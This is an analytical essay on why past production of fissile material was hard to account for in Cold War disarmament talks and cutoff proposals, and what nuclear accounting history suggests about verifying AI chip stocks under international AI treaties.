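Past production of enriched uranium was no easier to reconstruct. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that weapons need. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small amount of product with much more uranium-235 and a large amount of waste with less. To make one kilogram of 93% enriched uranium, the plant needs about 226 kilograms of natural uranium if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, but only about 182 kilograms if it contains 0.2%. One plant could therefore have made 24% more weapons material than another from the same amount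 of natural uranium.

Both processes also lose material. Some sticks to pipes and filters, and some goes out with the waste before anyone measures it properly. A government could claim larger losses than it had and keep the difference.

Inspectors couldn't have made up for poor records by searching, because the missing material would have taken up little space. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, a piece smaller than a grapefruit. Complete weapons were larger, but a government could still keep them in any guarded building.

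If a country had made 10,000 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors could check that figure only to within 5%, the uncertainty would be 500 kilograms, enough for about 80 bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. A country that kept those bombs after all others had disarmed would be the only nuclear power in the world.

### The change of policy in 1955

In November 1954 the UN General Assembly unanimously called for more work on a disarmament treaty that would include the elimination of nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada held the detailed talks in a subcommittee. In March 1955 the American delegation warned the subcommittee about the difficulty of "accounting fully for all past production of nuclear materials", according to the government history in ICAAD's collection.

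On 10 May the Soviet Union made a similar admission in a new proposal, quoted in the ICAAD history. It acknowledged "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making atomic and hydrogen weapons in secret, whereas the American warning had concerned material that already existed. Either problem could defeat a ban, but the Soviet Union still called for one.

The US government was already reconsidering its aims. In March President Eisenhower had appointed Harold Stassen as his special assistant for disarmament, a post Stassen held until February 1958, according to the Eisenhower Library. Stassen's staff produced a three-volume report within about ten weeks and added a fourth volume in June. Stassen presented the main findings on 26 May to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for defence and foreign policy.

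The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Stassen's first recommendation, that the United States "should no longer propose the elimination of nuclear weapons" as part of arms control. He suggested concentrating on the aircraft and missiles that would deliver them, and on early warning of a surprise attack. Eisenhower largely agreed that a ban offered little chance of removing the danger.

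Vice President Nixon pointed out that the plan would eventually have to include Communist China. Stassen replied that an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union would be enough for the first five or ten years. The United States would keep its large nuclear force during that time, so it wouldn't be particularly worried if the Soviets smuggled a few uncounted bombs to China.

The foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France discussed the problem in Geneva on 10 November. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings* summarises their speeches. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, said that nobody knew of an effective inspection system for nuclear weapons. Britain's Harold Macmillan argued that even a slight error or deception would be decisive with nuclear weapons, though not with conventional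 ones. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet minister, acknowledged technical difficulties but thought an agreement condemning nuclear weapons could still build confidence.

In the public debate at the United Nations in December, the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, defended a Western draft resolution that gave priority to limited measures countries could already check. According to the United Nations' summary record, *First Committee, 810th Meeting* (1955), he said nearly every speaker had recognised the "impossibility of totally accounting for nuclear weapons materials by any scientific means known". A treaty that abolished the weapons would therefore contain a promise nobody could enforce. Lodge described the accounting problem as a technical fact that only new technology could change, and the Western draft called for scientists to keep looking for a solution.

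Some delegates accepted the technical problem but disagreed about what followed from it. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 807th Meeting* (1955), Yugoslavia's Mates said that technical difficulties had become insurmountable only in combination with a lack of trust. He doubted that countries would ever trust one another completely while they were still heavily armed. Czechoslovakia's Nosek accused the Western powers of abandoning comprehensive disarmament and ignoring the ban on weapons of mass destruction.

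Nosek was partly right, since the Western governments were retreating from that goal and Lodge's argument suited a country with a nuclear lead. But Lodge's claim was more than a debating tactic, because Eisenhower and Stassen had reached much the same conclusion in private six months earlier, and the Soviet Union had conceded that controls could be evaded.

### From abolition to a production cutoff

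Even if nobody could count the fissile material already made, governments could try to stop making more. The ICAAD history records that on 1 February 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, again declined Eisenhower's proposal for aerial inspection. Eisenhower replied in March by offering to work towards an agreement to stop adding newly made fissile material to weapons stocks.

Stassen developed this idea into a production cutoff, and Eisenhower discussed it with his advisers on 11 September. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that the military would have to revise all its war plans if the United States stopped adding to its stock. Eisenhower told him some other way must be found. He worried about the cost of the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons to many more countries. He also thought a cutoff would leave the United States with a "very substantial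 nuclear capability", according to Burr.

The United States took the proposal to the United Nations in January 1957. Inspectors would first bring new production under control. Countries could then reduce their existing stocks and work out how much they had made in the past. This left the hardest part of the accounting until last. American officials hadn't settled whether the agreement would require countries to disclose their past stocks or let anyone verify them.

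On 31 May Stassen, in *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, gave the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, a more detailed plan. It had three steps:

1. Inspectors would have their system in place by 1 March 1959 at the sites that made or used fissile material, and at stockpiles of newly made material.
2. A month later, or as soon as possible after that, all new fissile material would go to non-weapons uses.
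3. Countries would then move agreed amounts of older material out of their weapons stocks, under inspection.

Stassen offered to split the transfers equally with the Soviet Union after subtracting a British share, or to have the United States provide 53% and the Soviet Union 47%. Under the second option, if the two countries transferred 200 kilograms between them, the United States would provide 106 kilograms and the Soviet Union 94.

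Inspectors can weigh an agreed amount, such as 94 kilograms, without knowing a country's total stock, which they would need to know to verify a 10% cut. Stassen made a similar argument about conventional arms in the same memorandum. The Soviet Union had proposed cutting these by 15%, and he replied that the United States didn't know what 15% of the Soviet total was and suggested that each side list specific weapons to give up instead. He also admitted that the United States had no precise information about how much fissile material the Soviet Union had put into weapons.

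A cutoff would still have left most existing material available for weapons. In April Stassen had reported that the Soviets were worried that the United States could keep making weapons from material it already had, and that Britain and France were suspicious too (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957*). His May memorandum offered to transfer any older material that wasn't in weapons when the cutoff began. But the cutoff was almost two years away, and he expected the United States to have hardly any such material by then. Countries would also keep the right to rebuild old weapons into new types.

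In August the Western countries presented the cutoff as part of a package with a suspension of nuclear tests and cuts in armed forces, and insisted that the parts could not be separated. The Soviet Union rejected the package and called for an absolute ban on nuclear weapons, and the London talks failed. Many nonaligned countries also disliked having to wait for a cutoff before getting a test ban. From 1958 the State Department therefore tried to make the cutoff a separate proposal.

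### How a cutoff favoured the larger stock

A production cutoff would have preserved the American lead. In February 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter told the NSC that the United States had a ten-to-one stockpile advantage. In July 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that if production stopped in mid-1963, the United States would have three times as much nuclear material as the Soviet Union. The Chiefs may have expected the Soviets to narrow the gap considerably by then, but both figures depended on estimates of a Soviet stock that no American had inspected.

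Suppose the United States had 300 units of fissile material and the Soviet Union had 100. If each made another 30 units a year for ten years, they would have 600 and 400, and the American lead would shrink from 3:1 to 1.5:1. If both stopped production instead, the lead would stay at 3:1.

Equal transfers would have increased it. The table starts with the same 300 and 100 units and removes 100 units in total.

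| Split of the transfer (US/Soviet) | US stock left | Soviet stock left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 250 | 50 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 53/47, Stassen's alternative | 247 | 53 | 4.7 to 1 |
| 60/40, a later American offer | 240 | 60 | 4.0 to 1 |
| 75/25 | 225 | 75 | 3.0 to 1 |

Even at 60/40, the Soviet Union would have given up a larger share of its stock than the United States. The gap would have narrowed from 200 units to 180, but the ratio would still have moved in America's favour. Only a 75/25 split would have kept the ratio the same.

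American officials knew this. In August 1960 the United States offered to set aside 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 if the Soviet Union did the same, and in 1962 it was prepared to go up to 50,000. A 1962 position paper noted that equal transfers would use up the Soviet stock before the American one, and it allowed negotiators to offer proportional transfers if the Soviets objected. Proportional transfers would have been fairer, but they would again have required knowing how much each side had.

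In Geneva in February 1964, the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin asked William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, why the Americans expected Moscow to accept a cutoff when the United States had been making fissile material for "five years longer". Foster replied that the United States had offered to give up more than the Soviet Union. The American cable reporting the conversation doesn't record an answer.

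The lead may have mattered less than the ratios suggest, since a country with enough weapons to destroy its opponent gains little from having three times as many. The Joint Chiefs accepted that a three-to-one lead in material wouldn't give the United States a proportionate military advantage, and expected it to help mainly with battlefield nuclear weapons and missile defences. A Soviet government with fewer weapons than it wanted would still have had good reason to refuse a cutoff. In November 1961 a Pentagon paper cited intelligence that the Soviet Union "has not yet met its stockpile requirements" and was therefore unlikely to support one.

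### Opposition in Washington and London

In a 1956 statement in ICAAD's collection, the US government claimed there was "only one reason" for the lack of a safe agreement: the Soviet Union's refusal to accept dependable controls. The government's own records also describe considerable opposition at home. In Stassen's last months in office, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy sided with the Joint Chiefs against his proposals. According to NSC minutes in the same collection, Lewis Strauss, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, objected that the test suspension Stassen wanted would set back American weapons programmes.

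The Atomic Energy Commission also opposed a version of the cutoff that would have closed production plants altogether. This version would have been easier to verify, because inspectors would only have had to confirm that the plants weren't running. But the commission wanted most American plants to keep operating to supply civilian users.

The dispute was most intense in 1960, before a planned summit in Paris. A joint study by the State and Defense Departments, led by the Boston lawyer Charles Coolidge, concluded that the United States needed more fissile material and shouldn't negotiate a cutoff yet. At the NSC meeting in February, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates and General Nathan Twining, Radford's successor, argued that air defence and missile defence would need large amounts of it.

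They also worried about tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in many nuclear weapons. Half of any supply decays in about 12 years, so a country's weapons would become less effective if it stopped making tritium. Eisenhower replied that the Soviet Union would have the same problem. To address this concern, the government later left tritium out of the proposed cutoff.

Eisenhower overruled the Pentagon and went ahead with the proposal. By July 1961 the Joint Chiefs were willing to accept a cutoff if it had effective verification, came with a test ban, excluded tritium and let the United States modernise its existing weapons. Military opposition had delayed the proposal and added conditions, but by the early 1960s it was no longer the main obstacle.

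Britain objected for different reasons. It had started making fissile material later than the two larger powers, and its weapons programme wasn't finished. In April 1958 British officials told the Americans that even a temporary shutdown could mean economic ruin, because the country needed the electricity. A month later they said they could accept a cutoff if the United States supplied the material to complete their weapons. Burr considers the need to complete the weapons the more fundamental reason. An agreement in July 1958 led to exchanges of weapons designs and material, but in 1964 Britain still said it couldn't support a cutoff.

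Some American officials may have expected the proposal to fail. In 1961 George McGhee, a senior State Department planner, thought an approach to Moscow was unlikely to succeed but would improve America's public image. Soviet calls for the immediate destruction of all nuclear weapons were no easier for Washington to accept.

### Inspection and secrecy

The Soviet Union also objected to inspection itself. In Geneva in 1955, Molotov argued that aerial photographs would give a foreign state information it could use for a surprise attack. American records suggest this fear was reasonable. In the 1960 NSC debate, Eisenhower defended the cutoff partly because verification would give the United States "broad access all through the Soviet Union". A 1961 panel led by James Perkins also noted that access would improve American intelligence.

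Without that access, a cutoff would have been hard to verify. Coolidge's study found that inspectors would have a good chance of detecting a plant that secretly sent output to weapons if the amount exceeded 1% of yearly production, and a poor chance if it was smaller. In 1960, 1% of American output was enough for about 70 weapons a year.

Estimates of the staff required varied widely. Coolidge's study estimated that monitoring a single enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, closely enough to suspect a 0.5% diversion would take nearly 370 people. It cited a figure of 13,000 people for a worldwide system by 1968. The Perkins panel thought that 350 inspectors could cover the whole Soviet Union and would probably detect a yearly diversion of 2% or more of the country's 1963 stock.

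The panel's target was much less strict, because it measured the diversion against the entire stock rather than one year's production. A country that diverted just under 2% each year could add nearly a fifth to its 1963 stock in ten years.

Secret plants posed an even harder problem. Coolidge's study warned that centrifuges, then a new way to enrich uranium, would be easier to hide than the existing plants. The Perkins panel concluded that inspectors would need a high degree of access to prove that a secret plant existed. A cutoff would have removed the need to reconstruct past production, but inspectors would still have had to search for undeclared sites.

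In June 1964 the United States proposed a less intrusive system. Inspectors would stay outside uranium enrichment plants and check the electricity and uranium going in against the declared output. They would have full access to the plants that separated plutonium from reactor fuel and could make a limited number of visits to suspected secret sites. This was a concession to secrecy, but it did not address the unequal stocks that Tsarapkin had complained about four months earlier.

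### The production cuts of 1964

By then the United States had more fissile material than it needed for some of its main military plans. In 1960 the State Department's policy planning director, Gerard Smith, had written that there was more than enough for the bomber force to retaliate against a Soviet attack. President Johnson began cutting production in 1964, and his cuts included ending production of highly enriched uranium for weapons. That April the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced cuts to Soviet plans, and Britain announced its own cuts.

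Each government announced its cuts without signing a treaty, accepting inspectors or declaring how much material it already had, and each could reverse them. The cuts were possible without a baseline figure for existing stocks because no government was giving up weapons it already had. A government that lied about its cuts would only have added to a stock that was already large. Because the cuts left existing stocks in place, they did little to reduce the danger from them.

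The formal cutoff proposal lost support in Washington as the American lead shrank. A 1965 review estimated that the Soviet Union could catch up during the 1970s. In 1968 Johnson declined to renew the proposal in a message to the Geneva talks. The Joint Chiefs, who had accepted a cutoff in 1961, now said they couldn't rule out a "significant disadvantage" for the United States. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission at the time, later explained that a cutoff had become less advantageous because the ratio between the two countries' stocks was falling quickly.

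## What later fissile material accounting achieved, and how chips differ

After the Cold War, some governments tried to count their fissile material, which negotiators in the 1950s had thought impossible. Only the United States and Britain have published figures for their military stocks, according to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* (Göttsche, 2024). South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and opened its production records to international inspectors. In all three countries, the records didn't quite match the material.

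### The American accounts

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012) updates a history that the department published in 1996. Staff compiled the original from paper records going back to the early 1940s and electronic records from the late 1960s onwards. The table shows the updated balance.

| | Tonnes of plutonium |
|---|---|
| Produced or acquired since 1944 | 111.7 |
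| Used, discarded, decayed or transferred | −14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Stock that should exist | 97.8 |
| Stock on hand in September 2009 | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.4 |

The inventory difference is the gap between the stock calculated from the records and the stock that staff can measure. Here it is about 2% of all the plutonium acquired. Göttsche writes that a moderately sophisticated weapon could contain as little as 3–4 kilograms, so 2.4 tonnes would be enough for 600 to 800 weapons, or for 400 at the 6 kilograms used in the Nagasaki bomb. But it is unclear whether any of the missing plutonium ever existed, because the early production figures are uncertain too.

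The department thinks a large part of the missing plutonium was discarded in waste. Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, sent waste to Idaho from 1954 to 1970, when nobody could measure its contents well. The original records listed 332 kilograms of plutonium in that waste, and a later study raised the estimate to 1,101 kilograms. Workers also recovered about 400 kilograms while clearing out Rocky Flats and Hanford, a production site in Washington state, which reduced the inventory difference from 2.8 tonnes in the 1996 history to 2.4 tonnes.

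The department recorded 7.8 tonnes as discarded waste, but its waste managers estimate that the waste contains 9.7 tonnes. If they are right, the extra 1.9 tonnes would explain most of the inventory difference. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary estimate of 12.7 tonnes. That would more than explain the difference and suggest that the United States made more plutonium than it recorded.

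The accounts for highly enriched uranium balance more closely in percentage terms. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Historical Material Balance*, a chapter of a study completed in 2001, lists 864.4 tonnes of uranium-235 acquired by September 1996 and an inventory difference of 3.2 tonnes, under 0.4%. If all of the difference had been in weapons-grade uranium, it would be enough for about 230 to 290 weapons, at Göttsche's figure of 12–15 kilograms each.

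The expected and actual uranium stocks in the study agree exactly, at 620.3 tonnes of uranium-235, but this is not independent confirmation, because the department had already entered the 3.2 tonnes as a removal. When staff tried to balance total uranium instead of uranium-235, they found 9.6 tonnes more than they could account for, probably because they had no records of uranium blending at one Oak Ridge plant before 1976.

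Another chapter, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Removals*, describes how such gaps build up. Some material is lost to waste and equipment without being measured, and an instrument that reads slightly high or low produces an error that grows over the years. Half of the 3.2-tonne gap arose at commercial sites, such as companies that made reactor fuel.

British officials had similar trouble. Göttsche reports that many of Britain's early uranium records no longer exist, and that some surviving figures are rounded or have no units. Both governments had full access to their own sites and staff. Foreign inspectors would probably have less access and more reason to suspect that a gap was deliberate.

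### South Africa's declaration

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the first attempt to check whether the declaration was complete. The most important site was a pilot enrichment plant that had made highly enriched uranium from 1978 to 1989, apart from a two-year interruption. Inspectors compared the uranium-235 that went into the plant with the amount in its products and waste.

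The two sides of the balance didn't match. Operators had measured the enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for checking measurements of the depleted uranium left over, because it was worth little money. Managers had also been unwilling to stop production and drain equipment for a stocktake. The plant's own yearly figures for missing material were so uncertain that the inspectors left them out of their evaluation.

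South Africa calculated that poor knowledge of the waste created an uncertainty of 526 kilograms in how much uranium-235 the plant could have put into highly enriched uranium. It said the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of that. A discrepancy that size was consistent with an honest declaration, but the IAEA couldn't strictly rule out that the country had made more than it declared.

Inspectors therefore looked for contradictions in other records, checking electricity use, transfers between plants, and which parts of the enrichment plant had been running at different times. These records agreed with one another and with the declared production. The inspectors were also fortunate that many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, because safeguards rules required operators to keep them for only five years.

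In September 1992 the IAEA reported no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. Six months later President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. Inspectors had checked the uranium without discovering that South Africa had used it in bombs. They had also visited Vastrap, the Kalahari site where South Africa had prepared shafts for a nuclear test. Their hosts told them that a building there was an air force store and workshop, and they found no evidence of testing.

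By September 1993, after examining many thousands of operating records, the IAEA judged that the plant's uranium-235 balance was consistent with the uranium fed into it. Work on the country's low-enriched uranium continued, according to the Belfer Center. Göttsche adds that inspectors took several more years to measure the waste fully, and only then stated that they had accounted for all the highly enriched uranium. The programme was small and the government cooperated, so a similar check of the American or Russian stock would be far harder.

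### Physical evidence of past production

A less cooperative government could invent its records. In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) warned that people who knew a plant well could write a false but consistent history of it. Experts can sometimes date old paper and ink, but someone could change a computer file without leaving a trace. Fetter therefore proposed looking for evidence in the reactors.

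A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Some neutrons instead strike permanent parts of the reactor, such as the graphite blocks that slow them down, and turn a few ordinary atoms there into radioactive ones. The number of these atoms rises in proportion to the total number of neutrons that have passed through. Inspectors could use this in four steps:

1. Take samples from several places in the reactor core.
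2. Measure a long-lived radioactive isotope in each sample. Calcium-41 and nickel-59 suit graphite, which contains traces of calcium and nickel.
3. Calculate how many neutrons passed through each place over the reactor's life.
4. Use the reactor's design and operating history to convert this into an estimate of total plutonium, then compare it with the declaration.

Fetter looked for isotopes that last at least 100 years, hardly occur in nature and don't come from the fuel, and only ten met all his conditions. Carbon-14 was one of them, but it also forms from nitrogen. Eight parts per million of nitrogen in the graphite would produce as much carbon-14 as the graphite's own carbon.

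Laboratories can measure the isotopes to within a few percent, but Fetter expected uncertainty about the reactor's design and operation to leave an error of about 10% in the final estimate. The United States produced 103.4 tonnes of plutonium. If the estimate for every reactor were off by 10% in the same direction, the total would be off by about 10 tonnes, four times the American inventory difference. For a country with 35 kilograms, Göttsche's rough figure for North Korea, a 10% error would be 3.5 kilograms, enough for about one weapon.

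The method also can't easily tell whether a reactor made plutonium or tritium, since both use spare neutrons.

Enriched uranium is harder to trace. A tonne of depleted uranium might be left over from making 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of reactor fuel. Fetter suggested measuring a third isotope, uranium-234, because making weapons-grade uranium leaves less of it in the waste. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in that waste is 10–12% higher than in waste from making reactor fuel. But the amount of uranium-234 in natural ore can also vary by more than 10%, so inspectors would probably need to know where the ore came from.

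In the early 1990s, the IAEA used a related method to detect a false declaration by North Korea. North Korea said it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. The plutonium it showed inspectors contained 2.4% plutonium-240, but samples of the separation waste indicated about 2.25%. The figures should have matched if the plutonium and waste came from the same batch. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of undeclared plutonium, but it couldn't reconstruct the full history.

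Göttsche expects that researchers will need at least another decade to fully develop and test the methods of nuclear archaeology. Some old reactors may no longer exist by the time inspectors want samples. Even if inspectors had a correct production total, a government could exaggerate how much material it had lost to waste or used in tests.

### The dispute over a cutoff treaty

The idea of a production cutoff returned in 1993, when the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban new fissile material for weapons. In March 1995 Gerald Shannon, Canada's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, reported agreement on a mandate for the negotiations. The mandate covered only production, but Shannon's report allowed delegations to raise the issue of existing stocks during the talks. This compromise let countries agree to negotiate without first settling whether the treaty would cover those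 stocks.

Pakistan wants the treaty to cover existing stocks. It argues that a ban on new production alone would lock in India's advantage. The Soviet Union had made a similar complaint about the American lead. Pakistan also objects to a 2008 exemption from nuclear trade rules that lets India import uranium for civilian reactors, because India can then save more of its own uranium for weapons. The conference works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked negotiations on a production-only treaty since 2009. Its refusal also lets it continue production. More than thirty years after Shannon's report, the conference hasn't produced a treaty.

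Existing stocks are large enough for the dispute to matter in practice. Göttsche cites an assessment by Pavel Podvig and Ryan Snyder that the world had about 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 530 tonnes of separated plutonium in 2019, including civilian material. Of the uranium, 749 tonnes was military material available for weapons but not in them. At 12–15 kilograms per weapon, that would be enough for 50,000 to 60,000 weapons after all fissile material production had stopped.

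Governments can reduce these stocks without a treaty. The American inventory of highly enriched uranium fell from 740.7 tonnes in 1996 to 585.6 tonnes in 2013, according to VOA News' *US Releases Uranium Inventory Information* (2016). Most other nuclear-armed countries keep their military totals secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they have done the same.

Göttsche describes a possible compromise called deferred verification. A country would declare all its weapons-usable material but keep some of it, including the material in weapons, in a segment that inspectors couldn't enter. Inspectors would measure this material only when it came out. A similar rule might make it easier for governments to declare classified data centres, but it would give much weaker protection, because chips could carry out a forbidden training run without leaving the building, whereas plutonium in a vault stays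 unused until someone takes it out.

### How chips compare with fissile material

Chips are easier to account for than fissile material in some ways and harder in others.

| Feature | Fissile material | AI chips | Easier to account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss over time | Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years | Perhaps a few percent fail each year | Chips |
| Measuring a known stock | Weighing and sampling, with errors that add up | Counting separate objects | Chips |
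| Makers | Mostly government programmes | A few companies that sell commercially | Chips |
| Signs of use | A stored weapon needs little power | Running chips need power and cooling | Chips, at large sites |
| Owners | Mostly governments and their contractors | Many private companies and institutions | Fissile material |
| Lawful uses | Few | Many, in most countries | Fissile material |
| Growth of the stock | Slow compared with chips | Roughly tripled in 2025 | Fissile material |
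| Amount needed for a violation | A few kilograms for one weapon | Depends on the limit and may fall quickly | Fissile material |

Missing chips matter less as they age. More than 99% of the plutonium-239 made in 1945 still exists, so an accounting error from that year still matters. If chips failed at the Titan supercomputer's average rate of about 4% a year, half of any undeclared stock would stop working within about 17 years. The rest would fall behind newer chips, though a production cap and better algorithms could offset some of that.

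Counting chips at a known site is much simpler than measuring plutonium, because chips don't dissolve, stick to pipes or leave in the waste a few milligrams at a time. Chip records are also newer. According to the 1996 plutonium history, as Göttsche quotes it, 68% of the inventory difference arose before the late 1960s, while chip makers sold roughly 90% of today's computing capacity after 2023. But most of these sales records are probably computer files, which Fetter considered the easiest kind to falsify.

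The closest chip equivalent to nuclear waste is broken hardware. An owner may have thrown away failed chips without recording it, just as Rocky Flats sent out more plutonium in its waste than it recorded.

Private ownership is a much bigger problem for chips than for plutonium. Some private organisations hold plutonium, usually in small sealed sources. The Department of Energy reports that an American programme took ten years to recover about 800 of these sources, containing little more than 14 kilograms of plutonium in total, from roughly 200 companies, universities and other sites. A chip inventory would involve far more owners, most of whom use their chips lawfully and want to keep them.

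The amount of fissile material needed for a weapon is also far more stable than the amount of computing needed for a given AI result. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the designs Göttsche describes use 3 or 4, a reduction of up to half over several decades. Better algorithms could reduce the computing needed much faster, so a chip count that was accurate enough when a treaty began might not be ten years later.

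Inspectors would also have less time to count chips, because the stock is growing so quickly. The United States produced its plutonium over more than four decades, while about two-thirds of the world's AI chip capacity at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. At that rate, a chip count that took as long as the nuclear material count in South Africa would be badly out of date before it was finished, so inspectors would have to register new chips while they counted the old ones.

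### Reconstructing past chip production

A chip factory has no obvious equivalent of irradiated graphite, a part that permanently records how much the plant has made, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on records of what went into the chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest inspecting chip factories to determine how much they produce and using customs data to track hardware and raw materials. They propose these methods mainly to detect violations, but old records of the same kind could also help inspectors estimate past output.

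Packaging records may be especially useful. Advanced packaging joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC dominates this step for frontier AI chips and that no current alternative has comparable scale or yield. Because only three companies make the memory, inspectors could compare memory deliveries with the number of finished chips.

Suppose, using invented figures, that memory makers delivered 10 million stacks of memory and each chip needed five. That would be enough for 2 million chips. If packaging ruined 3% of them, 1.94 million should exist, and a declaration of 1.8 million would leave 140,000 unexplained. If packaging had ruined 10%, there would be no gap. Inspectors would therefore need reliable failure rates from the factory, just as the inspectors in South Africa needed to know how much uranium-235 was in the waste.

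They would also need to know which models the factory made. The memory needed for a million H200s could supply nearly 1.8 million H100s. Since both models have the same rating, a false claim about the mix could hide almost 800,000 H100-equivalents. Fetter's tonne of depleted uranium is ambiguous in the same way, since it could have come from making very different products.

Records from several companies in different countries would be harder to fake than one government's reactor logs. To hide part of its output, a chip designer would need matching false records from the factory, the memory suppliers, the packaging plant and perhaps customs officials. This protection is weakest when one country makes the whole chip. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture and the use of older chips as ways to evade customs checks.

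Serial numbers could provide another estimate. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate how many Germany had built, and did much better than conventional intelligence. If numbers run in order from 1 and inspectors see a random sample of *k* chips, with *m* as the highest number, they can estimate the total as:

**total = m + m/k − 1**

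If the highest serial number among 99 sampled chips were 990,000, the estimate would be about 1 million chips. The formula would fail if a manufacturer skipped numbers or used separate series for different customers. A government could also keep the most recent chips out of the sample.

Even an accurate production total wouldn't show where the chips were. Nuclear archaeology has the same limitation, since it can estimate how much plutonium a reactor made but not where the plutonium is stored.

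### Nuclear lessons for AI treaties

Mauricio Baker examined this history in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He was fairly optimistic about checking AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. With enough preparation, he argued, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors had managed. Governments would need secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private data, and an early inspection system, even an incomplete one, that they could expand quickly.

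Wasil and colleagues later made some of these ideas more concrete by describing ten verification methods, several with nuclear or financial precedents. The IAEA, for example, uses satellite images to plan inspections and check what governments tell it. Wasil and colleagues also describe ways to evade such methods, such as building a data centre inside a power plant or releasing its heat into a large body of water. They note that nobody has yet established how well some methods that need special hardware would work.

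Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis weakens the case for optimism most where violations need few chips. Baker's conclusion was about projects with thousands of chips, but 32 H100-equivalents could break the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling within a year. Little in the nuclear record shows how to find such small hidden stocks. Göttsche writes that no reliable method exists for detecting undeclared warheads, and that inspectors usually couldn't be confident of noticing if a government left one or a few out of its declaration. Nuclear inspectors rely mostly on monitoring the plants that make the material and checking what governments declare. The same approach to chips would work best for new production and large declared sites.
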